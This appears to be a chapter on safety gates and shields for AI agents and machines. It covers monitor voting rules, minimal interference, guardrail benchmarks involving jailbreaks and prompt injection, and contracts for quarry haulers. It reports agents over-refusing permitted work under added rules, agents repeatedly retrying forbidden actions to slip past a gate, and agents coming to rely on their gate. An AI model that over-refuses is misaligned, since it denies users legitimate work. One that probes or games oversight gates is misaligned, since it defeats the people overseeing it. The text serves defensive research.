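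If both monitors must flag an action before the gate blocks it, the gate blocks a safe action only when both are wrong, but lets an unsafe action through when either misses it.

With three monitors and a rule that two must agree, a single mistake cannot cause either kind of error. The miss rate is the chance that at least two of the monitors miss the unsafe action:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725.

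The table compares these rules using the costs in the invoice example, for 10,000 payments of which 1% are fraudulent.

| Rule | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked | Cost if *S* = 0 | Cost if *S* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5% | 2% | $693 | $3,623 |
| Either of two may block | 0.25% | 3.96% | $417 | $5,335 |
| Both of two must agree | 9.75% | 0.04% | $969 | $1,911 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.73% | 0.12% | $83 | $1,193 |

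With two monitors, the company does better to let either one block alone if stopping is free, and to require both to agree if stopping costs $10, even though the gate then misses almost one fraud in ten. The three-monitor rule is cheapest in both cases, before counting the price of the extra monitors. All these results would be weaker if the monitors shared causes of failure.

Engineers at process plants such as refineries face the same choice. Several sensors may measure the pressure in one vessel, and a voting rule determines when to shut the process down. Engineers call a fault that would prevent a necessary shutdown a dangerous failure, and an unnecessary shutdown a spurious trip. Letting either of two sensors shut down the plant reduces dangerous failures but increases spurious trips, while requiring both to agree does the reverse. A spurious trip halts production, and restarting a plant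 can be hazardous, so *S* is rarely zero. A common compromise is two-out-of-three voting, which shuts the process down when at least two of three sensors call for it.

### What counts as interference

Researchers who design shields use "interference" to mean a gate's effect on an agent's choices. Bloem and colleagues require a shield to enforce its safety rules with minimum interference, changing the system's output only when necessary and as little as possible.

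They give the example of traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may be too complex to verify, since it might respond to waiting cars, pedestrians and the weather. Two of the safety rules are that the two roads must never both have a green light, and that both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle is approaching. The controller can show four combinations of red and green, with or without an emergency vehicle approaching, which makes eight cases. Four of these break a rule, and a shield with minimum interference changes only those four.

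Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, defines interference more formally. A shield's interference set for an agent contains every history of observations and actions after which the shield would overrule an action that the agent might choose. A shield is correct if every run it allows obeys the specification. It is minimally correct if, for every agent, its interference set is contained in that of every other correct shield. A minimally correct shield therefore never interferes with an agent that already obeys the specification.

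A block usually counts as "necessary" if the action would be unsafe in the worst case. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a shield for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Once the inflow valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres may flow in each second, so the shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, opening it would often be harmless because water may also be flowing out, but the shield still blocks the action because an overflow is possible.

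Some of these blocks are false by the earlier definition, because the action would have been safe, but shielding theory classes them as necessary interference. The shield corresponds to the decision rule with *H* infinitely large, so the threshold falls to zero and any possibility of a violation justifies a block.

Probabilistic shields are less strict. Cano Córdoba describes a rule that compares an action *a* with the safest action available. If *P*(*a*) is the best chance of avoiding harm after taking *a*, and *P*\* is the best chance available in the current situation, the shield allows *a* when

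*P*(*a*) ≥ λ*P*\*,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 allows every action, and setting it to 1 allows only the safest. Suppose a car is sliding on ice and even its best manoeuvre has a 10% chance of a crash. With λ = 0.99, the shield allows any action with at least an 89.1% chance of avoiding one. A gate that blocked every action with more than a 1% risk would block them all, including the best manoeuvre.

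*Follow the STARs* (2025) distinguishes two notions of minimal interference. One allows the shield to disable an action only if it could lead to a violation within a limited number of steps, whatever the agent does next. The other minimises an expected cost, measured by how often the shield makes the agent choose a non-optimal action. Neither measures how much is lost each time the shield interferes. Cano Córdoba points out that his definition gives every interference the same importance, and suggests assigning costs when some matter more than others. For the bill-paying agent, a shield that only counts interventions would treat a blocked order for paper clips and a blocked payroll as equally bad.

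### The gate that blocks everything

If doing nothing never violates a pure safety specification, a gate that blocks every action satisfies it. In Bloem and colleagues' example, a shield could keep both traffic lights red forever. The two roads would never have green lights at the same time, and both lights would be red whenever an emergency vehicle arrived, but no other traffic could cross.

A gate that blocks every action violates safety rules only when inaction is itself unsafe. In Alshiekh and colleagues' hot-water tank example, the tank would eventually run dry if the valve stayed closed, so the shield opens the valve when the level gets too low. They also require the shield to leave the agent at least one permitted action at every step.

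For an office agent, someone has to add a requirement about safe actions. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) describes one called transparency. Enforcement is sound if the system always obeys the rule when the gate is attached, and transparent if the gate doesn't change the behavior of a system that already obeyed the rule. One example in the paper is a server that must answer each request before accepting another on the same port. A gate that suppresses all requests on those ports is sound but not transparent, because it also cuts off a server that answers every request. A gate that suppresses only a second request made before the first is answered is both sound and transparent.

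For some rules, a gate cannot stop every violation without also interfering with agents that obey the rule. Suppose a company decides that no agent may be able to both register and pay suppliers. A gate can monitor what an agent does, but not everything it could have done. If the gate blocks registrations, it interferes with agents that could only register suppliers and were therefore obeying the rule. Blocking payments causes the same problem for agents that could only pay suppliers. The company would have to enforce this rule when it gives agents their permissions, before they start work.

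Another option is to require progress, such as eventually paying every valid invoice. Blocking alone can't enforce this, and a gate that can also insert actions has to decide when to do so. Cano Córdoba gives the example of an agent that can do *a* or *b* and must do *a* at least once. If the agent keeps choosing *b*, a correct shield must eventually force *a*. But the agent might have chosen *a* one step later, which would make the intervention unnecessary. This is true however long the shield waits, so no minimally correct shield exists. Cano Córdoba proves that one does exist for safety rules in a game with a finite number of states and full information, whenever the rules can be satisfied.

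Even a very permissive rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will do useful work. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that an agent send a mathematical proof with each tool call, showing that the call stays within agreed limits. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, an agent must book three hotel nights within a total travel budget of €2,000. It can book one night for €900 as long as the budget still holds. A simpler gate might cap each night at €650, which would protect the same budget but block the €900 booking even if the other two nights cost only €500 each.

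Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their requirement is no stricter than it has to be, given the models of what the tools can do and what the agent can see. The Airlock may still block a safe call if those models are too cautious or the agent cannot find a proof in time. If the Airlock rejected every call, the client would stay within budget and get back the €300 held as payment for the agent, but would have no trip. Ciliberto and colleagues say that tests should report completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls, so that a system cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

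A specification for the bill-paying gate could set a maximum miss rate, a minimum permissiveness and a minimum share of valid invoices paid on time. A gate that blocked everything would meet the first requirement but fail the other two.

### Unknown probabilities

The decision rule depends on *q*, which is often unknown. One way to estimate it is from past actions of the same kind, using the same 3/*n* limit as for tests of a gate. To show that the chance of fraud is below the 1% threshold, the company needs about 300 comparable payments, all of them honest. If a bad payment would cost $9,999 and *S* is zero, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the company needs about 30,000 such payments. So the more harm an action could do, the more evidence it takes to justify allowing it, and a new supplier has no past payments to provide that evidence.

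When the estimate is uncertain, the company can hold the payment and look for more information. It could also use the highest plausible value of *q*, but then the gate would again tend to block nearly everything unfamiliar.

Past frequencies are even less useful if the agent is looking for weaknesses in the gate. The guarantees of the shields and the Airlock depend on accurate models of the machine or the tools, rather than on an estimate of how likely the agent is to misbehave. With accurate models, they cover any agent, including a malicious one, as long as it cannot bypass the gate.

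### Harm that cannot be undone

In an expected-cost calculation, a 1% chance of losing $9,900 counts the same as a certain loss of $99. This is reasonable for a company that makes thousands of payments, since gains and losses average out. It is much less reasonable if one loss would bankrupt the company or kill someone. Ciliberto and colleagues similarly argue for preventing breaches of an agreement instead of relying on damages afterwards, because compensation cannot undo every harm.

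A company could therefore limit the total risk of irreversible harm before it weighs costs. To keep this risk below 1 in 1,000 over a task of 40 actions, it could allow each action at most a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing such harm. The decision rule would then apply only to actions within that limit.

Blocking an action can also cause irreversible harm, for example when a stopped car delays an ambulance. This can be a reason not to block, so a limit on irreversible harm has to include harm caused by stopping.

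### When other people bear the cost

The rule adds up everyone's losses, but whoever sets the threshold may bear only some of them. Suppose a robotaxi company faces the same figures as before, with *V* = 1, *H* = 99 and *S* = 10, but other drivers bear all the harm from its stopped cars. If the company ignores *S*, it will stop its cars whenever the risk of continuing is above 1%, although the threshold that counts everyone's losses is 11%. At a risk of 5%, stopping has an expected loss of 0.95 for the company but 10.95 in total, while continuing has an expected loss of 4.95.

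A company can also stop too rarely. Suppose *S* is zero and outsiders bear 90 of the 99 units of harm from an unsafe action. If the company counted only its own losses, it would set its threshold at 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, instead of 1%. It would then let through many actions that are not worth the risk to others.

An agreement between an agent's owner and its client doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an agreement can benefit both parties while harming other people, and that reliable enforcement can make threats more credible. They suggest that some contracts might need extra approval or disclosure before an Airlock enforces them. They say that deciding which agreements to permit requires institutions beyond the enforcement mechanism.

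## What blocking has cost in measured tasks

To decide whether a gate is worth using, a company needs to know how often the gate makes mistakes and how those mistakes affect the work. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that an agent attempts with and without a gate. The most direct measure is the drop in the share of tasks the agent completes. False blocks, delay and money have to be measured separately. A false block doesn't lower the completion rate if the agent finds another way to finish the task or would have failed anyway, and a gate that never blocks a safe action can still be slow.

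### Robots in a simulated home

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails on robots that plan with a language model in a simulated home. The robots received 300 safe chores and 300 dangerous instructions, such as ones that would start a fire. The researchers disguised the dangerous instructions with five jailbreak attacks, which change a request so that a language model does not refuse it. Some guardrails checked the instruction before the robot made a plan, some checked the finished plan, and others checked each action just before it took effect.

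With the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as its planner and no guard, the robot completed 61.87% of the safe chores.

| Guard | Safe chores falsely blocked | Safe chores completed | Attacks that caused the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.87% | 41.91% |
| Llama Guard, checking the instruction's text | 2.68% | 59.20% | 17.69% |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan and a camera image | 18.12% | 50.67% | 27.27% |
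| EMBGuard, checking the plan alone | 26.76% | 45.15% | 18.21% |
| RoboSafe, checking every action | 74.92% | 20.74% | 15.07% |

Llama Guard and RoboSafe gave similar protection, but the robot completed almost three times as many chores with Llama Guard.

With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe cut the share of attacks that caused harm from 47.74% to 5.75%, while the next best guard cut it to 13.41%. But RoboSafe blocked 91% of the safe chores, and the completion rate fell from 64.77% to 11.33%. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, lowered the completion rate by only one percentage point, to 63.76%, but let 35.55% of attacks cause harm.

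The choice between those two depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose one instruction in 100 is an attack. Compared with AgentSpec, RoboSafe prevents 29.8 more harmful outcomes per 100 attacks and loses 52.4 more chores per 100 safe instructions. It is the better choice only if a harmful outcome is at least

(0.99 × 52.4)/(0.01 × 29.8) ≈ 174

times as bad as a lost chore. A house fire is easily that bad, and a broken plate probably isn't. Even a household that worries about fire might switch off a robot that finishes only one chore in nine, and then it would have neither the chores nor a use for the guard.

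Surprisingly, adding camera images made Llama Guard and EMBGuard more permissive without making them better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. They made fewer false blocks but missed more attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture of an ordinary kitchen may dilute the warning signs in the instruction.

### How false blocks become lost tasks

Suppose false blocks fall on chores at random and each one ends the chore. If *C*<sub>0</sub> is the completion rate without a guard and *f* is the share of safe tasks that the guard blocks, the completion rate with the guard should be

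*C* = *C*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *f*).

When EMBGuard checks the plan alone, the formula gives 61.87% × 0.7324 = 45.3%, close to the measured 45.15%. With the camera image, it gives 50.7%, against a measured 50.67%. The close match suggests that a robot stopped by EMBGuard almost never finished its chore another way.

The formula gives 15.5% for RoboSafe, below the measured 20.74%. RoboSafe can suggest a corrected action when it rejects one, which may have kept some chores from failing.

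The formula also explains why a gate appears to do less harm when the agent is weak. EMBGuard blocked 26.76% of the safe chores but lowered completion by under 17 percentage points, because the robot would have failed many of the blocked chores anyway. For a robot that could complete 95% of its chores, the same false-block rate would lower completion by about 25 points. Upgrading the agent therefore increases the average loss from each false block, even if the gate's error rate stays the same.

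### Coding agents that gave up too early

A blocked robot has little choice about what happens next, but a coding agent can skip a prohibited step and continue with the rest of its task. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) studied whether coding agents do this. Before the agent acts, their system shows it the relevant rules from a set of 15 drawn from records of earlier failures. One rule prohibits weakening a failing test unless the task calls for it. AgentGuard is not a gate because it cannot intercept actions, but the experiment shows how an agent behaves when it encounters a prohibition mid-task.

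The agent, Claude Code running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without them. Each task mixed legitimate work with one trap, such as an unsafe request or a command that did not exist. The rules cut the share of runs with abnormal behavior from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share of runs in which the agent avoided such behavior, handled the trap correctly and finished all the legitimate work rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

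Reviewers judged that the rules made the agent lose useful work in 55 of the 300 runs. In 29 of those, the rules also prevented an abnormal action. In 25, they brought no benefit, and in the remaining run the agent did something abnormal that it had not done without the rules.

The main problem was that in 58 runs the agent refused, skipped or abandoned work that was still safe, possible and allowed. This never happened without the rules. For example, an agent that rightly refuses to delete a folder might also skip updating an unrelated help page, even though that was part of its task. But in 100 of the 129 runs where the rules prevented abnormal actions, the agent lost no legitimate work.

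The share of runs in which the agent completed all the legitimate work fell from 49.0% to 42.0%. Dai and Wang say this is no evidence of a systematic loss because the difference is not statistically significant. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3, so the experiment does not rule out a large loss. The increase in unnecessary refusals is statistically significant. The reviewers could also see which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgments.

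### Agents that use office tools

Many tests of tool-using agents involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction for the bill-paying agent to send the money to a different account. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a gate for such agents, a small language model that checks each tool call before it runs. They tested it with one agent on three benchmarks. AgentDojo has tasks such as managing email and booking travel, AgentDyn has longer and less predictable ones, and AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out openly harmful requests.

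| Benchmark | Harmless tasks completed, without and with StepGuard | Attack success or harm score, without and with StepGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 89.7%, 90.7% | 25.1%, 1.2% |
| AgentDyn | 73.3%, 66.7% | 21.2%, 9.3% |
| AgentHarm | 70.9%, 52.8% | 22.8, 3.4 |

Zheng and colleagues report an average loss of 2.8 points. That figure combines a gain of 1 point on AgentDojo, which may be chance, with a loss of 6.6 points on AgentDyn. It leaves out AgentHarm, where the loss was 18.1 points.

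They also examined 307 false alarms by hand. These came from separate tests in which StepGuard labelled recorded actions and finished runs, so no agent lost any work. In 134 cases the agent had made legitimate use of a sensitive tool. In 79 it had met something suspicious and dealt with it safely, and in 64 StepGuard had flagged poor work, such as inefficient planning, as dangerous. The first kind of error would be awkward for the bill-paying agent, since every payment uses a sensitive tool. False blocks would probably stop payments rather than background work such as looking up suppliers.

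The false-alarm rate on recorded examples poorly predicts how much blocking will reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. StepGuard wrongly flagged 21.6% of the safe examples in these tests, yet the agent completed as many AgentDojo tasks with it as without it. The recorded examples may be harder to judge than everyday actions, and a running agent can revise a blocked call.

A small drop in false flags can help an agent complete more tasks. An earlier version of StepGuard wrongly flagged 24.7% of the safe examples. After the developers changed its training to give more weight to whichever kind of action it judged less accurately, that rate fell by about 3 percentage points. Task completion rose by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, while attack success rose by only 0.3 points on each.

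DreamGuard is a small neural network that estimates how risk builds up over a whole run, since a series of harmless-looking steps can end in a leak of confidential files. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, tested it with GPT-5.1 as the agent on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. The safety rate on the unsafe cases rose from 18.75% to 72.92%, while completion of the harmless ones fell from 94.23% to 90.38%.

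That fall is two tasks, from 49 of the 52 to 47. The agent also completed 47 with each of three other guards, so the test cannot distinguish the four guards' effects from one another, or reliably from no effect. It does show a real loss with SafePred, a guard that uses a language model to predict an action's consequences. With SafePred, the agent completed only 35 of the 52 tasks.

DreamGuard's false-alarm rate also varied with the kind of work. Lin and colleagues trained it and set its alarm thresholds on one benchmark, where it raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs. With the same thresholds, the rate was 29.4% on recorded runs from AgentDojo. A company that buys a gate based on its published false-alarm rate could therefore see a rate several times higher on its own tasks.

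### A guard with no measurable cost

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, found no drop in task completion when they tested a guard developed by their own organisation, Responsible AI Labs. They ran four language models through 400 scenarios in areas such as banking, health records and system administration, for 1,600 runs per version of the guard. One version examines each proposed tool call and allows it, issues a warning or blocks it. It reduced the share of runs with an unsafe action from 10.6% to 7.7%, while the task completion rate went from 70.2% to 70.8%.

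There are three possible reasons for such a result. The guard may be very accurate, it may rarely intervene, or the agents may fail so often that the guard's mistakes hardly affect the result.

The second explanation fits the figures best. About seven in ten unsafe actions still took place after the guard was added. The guard wrongly blocked only 2.2% of safe actions. If each of those blocks had ended a task, completion would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points (2.2% of 70.2%). If the runs were independent, chance could shift the difference between two groups of 1,600 runs by about 3 points in either direction, so the experiment was too small to detect the expected 1.5-point drop.

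The baseline completion rate is also uncertain, because the study's text gives about 70% but a chart caption gives 34–38%. These figures cannot both describe the same measure, so they may use different denominators. If the lower figure is right, the expected loss shrinks to about 0.8 points and would be even harder to detect. On either baseline, a guard that seldom blocks actions reduces completion only slightly, and the result does not show how much a stricter guard would reduce it.

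### Delay and money

The time a guard needs depends mainly on whether it calls a large language model. Wang and colleagues measured the processing time each guard added to a household chore. AgentSpec's fixed rules added almost no time, and guards built on a single small model added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. RoboSafe, which uses a language model to reason about every action, added 22.81 seconds.

Total running time can understate the delay a guard adds, because a false block ends a task early. With one version of EMBGuard, the robot took 4% less time on the safe chores than with no guard. A gate that immediately rejected every instruction would take even less time, so a delay figure is hard to interpret without the completion rate.

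StepGuard takes about 0.6 seconds per call. With about four calls per task, it adds 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total time. DreamGuard averages 25 milliseconds, compared with five to seven seconds for GuardAgent, which reasons with a language model. None of these delays would matter much to the bill-paying agent, but a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 60 centimetres while StepGuard checked one action and 2.5 centimetres while DreamGuard did.

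Dai and Wang also found that their rules raised the average cost of a run from 15.8 to 16.2 cents and its length from 93 to 97 seconds. Because more runs succeeded, the cost per fully successful run fell from about 73 cents to 46. But every task in that experiment contained a trap. On ordinary tasks, the rules would have fewer failures to prevent, so the extra expense might bring no benefit.

### Giving the agent a reason

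Suppose the bill-paying agent reads an invoice with a hidden instruction to email the company's supplier list to a stranger, and plans to pay the invoice and send the email. A gate that rejects the whole plan stops the leak but also leaves a genuine invoice unpaid. The gate could instead return the plan for revision, with a notice that the instruction to send the email did not come from the agent's employer. The agent could then pay the invoice without sending the email.

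*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a system built around this idea. Before each tool call, a guard model named Tri-Guard reads the user's request, the history of the run and the proposed action, then chooses one of three responses.

- "Proceed" lets the action run.
- "Refuse" makes the agent decline the request and end the task.
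- "Update" gives the agent a written explanation and asks for a revised plan.

Tri-Guard also checks the revised plan. If it hasn't approved a plan after a set number of attempts, the run ends without the action taking effect.

The researchers compared Tri-Guard with TS-Guard, an existing guard that mainly rates how risky a tool call is, in the same framework. The table shows their results when attackers hid instructions in the agent's tool outputs. Each cell shows the share of users' tasks that the agent completed, then the share of attacks that succeeded.

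| Agent | No guard | With TS-Guard | With Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.6%, 99.5% | 0.6%, 4.2% | 61.6%, 6.1% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 57.7%, 60.2% | 30.6%, 4.4% | 75.1%, 7.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 36.4%, 88.7% | 13.2%, 4.0% | 81.3%, 6.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.4%, 27.4% | 52.3%, 3.5% | 72.8%, 11.4% |

Both guards stopped most attacks, but agents completed fewer tasks with TS-Guard than with no guard. They completed more with Tri-Guard, because the attacks had been distracting them from their tasks. Tri-Guard helped GPT-5.1 least, since that model resisted most attacks without a guard. Its completion rate rose by only about 2 points, and attacks on it succeeded three times as often as with TS-Guard. Tri-Guard lets an agent continue after a warning, which gives it another chance to do the wrong thing.

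The two guards also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the explanation. Verma and colleagues ran a cleaner test by adding a revision step to the same guard. The share of runs with an unsafe action fell from 7.7% to 7.1%, a difference well within chance, and completion rose very slightly, from 70.8% to 71.3%.

They saw a larger effect on written answers. They gave the models up to three attempts to improve 426 answers that had scored below 7 out of 10 on criteria such as safety and reliability. Models reached the required score in 49.1% of cases when they simply tried again, and in 60.3% when they received an explanation of the faults. The answers were about equally useful with or without the explanation. A separate model that rewrote the answers succeeded in 96.9% of cases, but their average usefulness fell from 4.70 to 3.65 out of 5;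 a rewrite can pass the check by removing parts that the user needed.

Feedback works best when the agent can separate the unsafe part of a task from the rest. If the whole request is harmful, there is no safe part to keep. On AgentHarm, GPT-5.1's combined score for helpfulness and safety was 80.3 without a guard and 79.7 with Tri-Guard. Narrower intervention can also help physical machines. Sheikhi and colleagues' simulated robots did better when the gate stopped replacing every robot's command at once.

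A detailed reason can also help an agent that is trying to get past the gate. StepGuard asks the agent to reconsider but does not reveal its own reasoning. Even without a reason, repeated attempts weaken a gate. If it misses 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries five different versions of a forbidden action will get at least one through with probability

1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 23%.

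A gate that allows revisions therefore needs a limit on attempts, like the one in TRIAD. It may also need to alert a person when an agent keeps proposing the same kind of action.

RoboGuard sends rejected plans back to the robot for revision, which also takes time. Some of the runs it stopped took up to 3.8 times as long as they would have with no guard.

### Training an agent behind a gate

In all these experiments, the guarded agents had already finished training. Developers can also use a gate during training, which is attractive for physical machines because a robot makes many dangerous mistakes while it learns. However, the agent may come to depend on the gate.

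In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to choose those that earn a higher reward. Suppose the agent trains behind the simple gate that limits every command to the range −1 to 1. If it sends 1.7, the machine receives 1. Commands of 1.7 and 1 therefore produce the same movement and earn the same reward, so nothing in the training discourages the unsafe one. An agent that learned to send 1.7 would look safe until someone removed the gate or the gate failed.

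A truck could learn a more dangerous habit in the same way. If its gate always brakes in time, driving at full speed towards an obstacle has no penalty and may even save a few seconds. The truck also never gets into situations just beyond the gate's limit, so it doesn't learn to recover from them.

Developers can discourage this by subtracting a penalty *c* from the reward whenever the gate changes a command:

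reward = *r* − *c* if *u*<sub>act</sub> ≠ *u*<sub>des</sub>, and *r* otherwise.

If the penalty *c* is too small, the agent may keep relying on the gate despite it. If *c* is too large, the agent may stay so far from the limit that it works slowly or avoids difficult jobs. This lost performance is another effect of blocking, but a count of false blocks would not include it because the agent never proposes the actions it has learned to avoid.

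Developers can test whether an agent depends on its gate by running it in simulation with the gate switched off and comparing it with an agent trained without one. They should also count interventions while the gate is on, because an agent that triggers the gate on every trip may complete its work safely, but only because of the gate.

### Why most results cannot be ranked

The table lists the change in completion from each study.

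| Study and guard | Tasks counted | Completion without guard | Completion with guard | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, RoboSafe with DeepSeek | Safe household chores | 61.9% | 20.7% | −41.1 |
| Dai and Wang, AgentGuard | Legitimate parts of coding tasks with a trap | 49.0% | 42.0% | −7.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues, StepGuard | Harmless AgentDyn tasks | 73.3% | 66.7% | −6.6 |
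| Lin and colleagues, DreamGuard | 52 harmless tool tasks | 94.2% | 90.4% | −3.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama Guard with DeepSeek | Safe household chores | 61.9% | 59.2% | −2.7 |
| Verma and colleagues, RAIL Guard | Tool-call scenarios | 70.2% | 70.8% | +0.6 |
| Sun and colleagues, Tri-Guard with GPT-5.1 | Users' tasks during an attack | 70.4% | 72.8% | +2.3 |

Three of the studies tested TS-Guard. Completion was 3.1 points higher with TS-Guard than without it in Zheng and colleagues' AgentDojo test, 3.8 points lower in Lin and colleagues' test, and 18.1 points lower in Sun and colleagues' test with hidden instructions. The last two tests used the same agent model, GPT-5.1. The differences must come largely from the tasks, the presence of attacks, what the agent was told after a block, and chance, so comparing results across the studies does not give a reliable ranking of guards.

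Comparisons within a single study are more reliable because every guard faces the same agent and tasks, but an overall ranking still depends on how much weight safety, usability and speed each get. Wang and colleagues averaged five scores covering these qualities with equal weight, which put Llama Guard's check of the instruction text first and RoboSafe last. Someone who cared mainly about preventing fires would weight the scores differently and might reverse the order.

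A company can get a better answer by running its own agent on its own tasks with and without the gate, but it needs many tasks to detect a small loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the completion rate from 90% to 88%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 3,800 tasks with the gate and 3,800 without it.

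## Specifying gates for systems of systems

A company can test a gate on its own agent and find that the gate blocks the right actions with little loss of performance. That result may not hold in a system of systems, where other machines or programs depend on what the agent does. In a quarry, for example, a gate that stops a truck for a person on the road protects the person, but the vehicle behind may hit the truck.

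Such accidents are harder to prevent when the machines have different makers or owners. A farmer might connect one manufacturer's baler to another's tractor and let the baler control the tractor's speed. Each manufacturer can show that its own machine is safe, but perhaps nobody has checked what the tractor does when a gate cuts off the baler's commands. With 20 models of tractor and 50 of baler, there are 1,000 pairs to check. The group can also change during operation, as when a truck joins a convoy, leaving no time to check it by hand.

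### Two haulers in a quarry

The University of York's *Safety assurance of cooperating construction equipment in semi-automated sites (SUCCESS)* describes a study of a fleet of machines at the "Electric Site", a Volvo Construction Equipment quarry site. The project team, from Volvo, Mälardalen University in Sweden and a safety assessment company, points out that current safety standards focus on single machines, so engineers who assess each machine separately may miss dangerous situations. The team turned Volvo's training simulators into a digital twin, a simulated copy of the site, and used it to check safety requirements and run dangerous scenarios. They also studied geofences, virtual boundaries that can keep machines out of an area while it is risky.

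A made-up example with two haulers shows what an assessment of one machine can miss. Both travel at 5 metres per second, one behind the other, when a gate stops the leader. The follower notices after 1 second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs

5 × 1 + 5²/(2 × 2.5) = 10 metres.

The leader also moves forward while stopping. If it stops in 8 metres, the follower stops without touching it as long as the gap was at least 2 metres. If the leader stops in 3 metres, the gap must be at least 7 metres.

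The 2-metre figure is slightly too small because it is based only on where the haulers stop. If both brake at a steady rate, they are closest about 2.7 seconds after the leader starts to brake, while both are still moving, and they need a gap of about 2.1 metres. The 7-metre figure is right because the leader stops long before the follower does.

Better brakes on the lead hauler can therefore cause a collision. Suppose the haulers normally keep 2.5 metres apart, and a mechanic fits the leader with brakes that stop it in 3 metres instead of 8. The leader is now safer for anyone in front of it, but in an emergency stop the follower will hit it at more than 4 metres per second.

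The leader's stopping distance *s* therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. If the leader has to stop for a person 12 metres ahead, and the follower relies on it to take at least 8 metres, the requirement is

8 ≤ *s* ≤ 12.

If people can step out only 6 metres ahead, no stopping distance meets both limits. The site would then have to increase the gap to 4 metres or slow the haulers.

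### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers can write promises like these as assume-guarantee contracts. Mazo, Compton and colleagues (2024), in *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures*, set out the standard definition, in which a contract is a pair

*C* = (*A*, *G*).

*A* contains the behaviors that the contract assumes, and *G* those that it guarantees. A behavior is one possible history of the whole system, such as the positions and speeds of both haulers over a shift. A component *M*, represented by the set of behaviors it makes possible, fulfils the contract if

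*A* ∩ *M* ⊆ *G*.

A contract's guarantee must hold whenever its assumption does. The lead hauler's contract might assume a load of at most 20 tonnes and guarantee a stopping distance of 8 to 12 metres. The follower's contract might assume that the leader takes at least 8 metres to stop and guarantee that the haulers will not touch if they start 2.5 metres apart.

To combine contracts, engineers first put them in saturated form, which means adding to *G* every behavior that breaks the assumption. The same components still fulfil the contract. The combination of two saturated contracts is

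*C*<sub>1</sub> ⊗ *C*<sub>2</sub> = ((*A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>) ∪ ¬(*G*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *G*<sub>2</sub>), *G*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *G*<sub>2</sub>),

where ¬ stands for all behaviors outside a set. The pair of components gives both guarantees. Both assumptions must hold, except in histories that cannot happen while both components keep their guarantees. For the haulers, the leader's guarantee ensures that the follower's assumption is true, so the only assumption left for the site to check is the limit on the load.

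A contract requires nothing of a component once the assumption fails. A hauler carrying 30 tonnes might take 15 metres to stop and hit the person without breaking its contract. The site therefore needs another safeguard, such as a scale that keeps an overloaded hauler from starting.

One contract can safely replace another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A new hauler that stops in 9 to 11 metres with up to 25 tonnes could replace the old leader, but one that stops in 3 to 12 metres could not, even though its brakes are better.

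### What a gate's contract has to include

A contract for a hauler's normal driving covers, for example, its route and top speed. A gate interrupts that driving, so the gate's contract also needs clauses for the machines and people that rely on the hauler.

| Clause | What it fixes | Example for the lead hauler |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The conditions that close the gate | A person less than 15 metres ahead |
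| Time to act | The longest delay between trigger and cut | 0.2 seconds |
| Behavior after the cut | What the machine does without new commands | Stops on its path in 8 to 12 metres and holds its brakes |
| Notice | Who receives a warning, and how soon | The follower, by radio, within 0.2 seconds of the cut |
| Release | Who may let the machine move again, and when | An operator who has checked the road |

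The clauses have to fit together. In this example, the hauler travels 1 metre before the gate acts and up to 12 metres while stopping, so it comes to rest at least 2 metres from the person. If the time to act rose to 1 second, the hauler could hit the person.

Warning the follower by radio can shorten the gap the haulers need. If the follower receives a message 0.2 seconds after the leader starts to brake, instead of noticing after a second, it needs 6 metres to stop instead of 10. Even behind a leader that stops in 3 metres, the gap could then be 3 metres instead of 7. The leader could also send the message first and wait 0.2 seconds before braking. This would reduce the required gap to 2 metres, but the leader would travel a metre further towards the person.

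A shorter gap makes the follower depend on the radio, so the contract also has to cover lost messages. The follower could keep the short gap only while it receives a regular signal from the leader, and fall back to 7 metres when the signal stops.

### Certificates that machines check during operation

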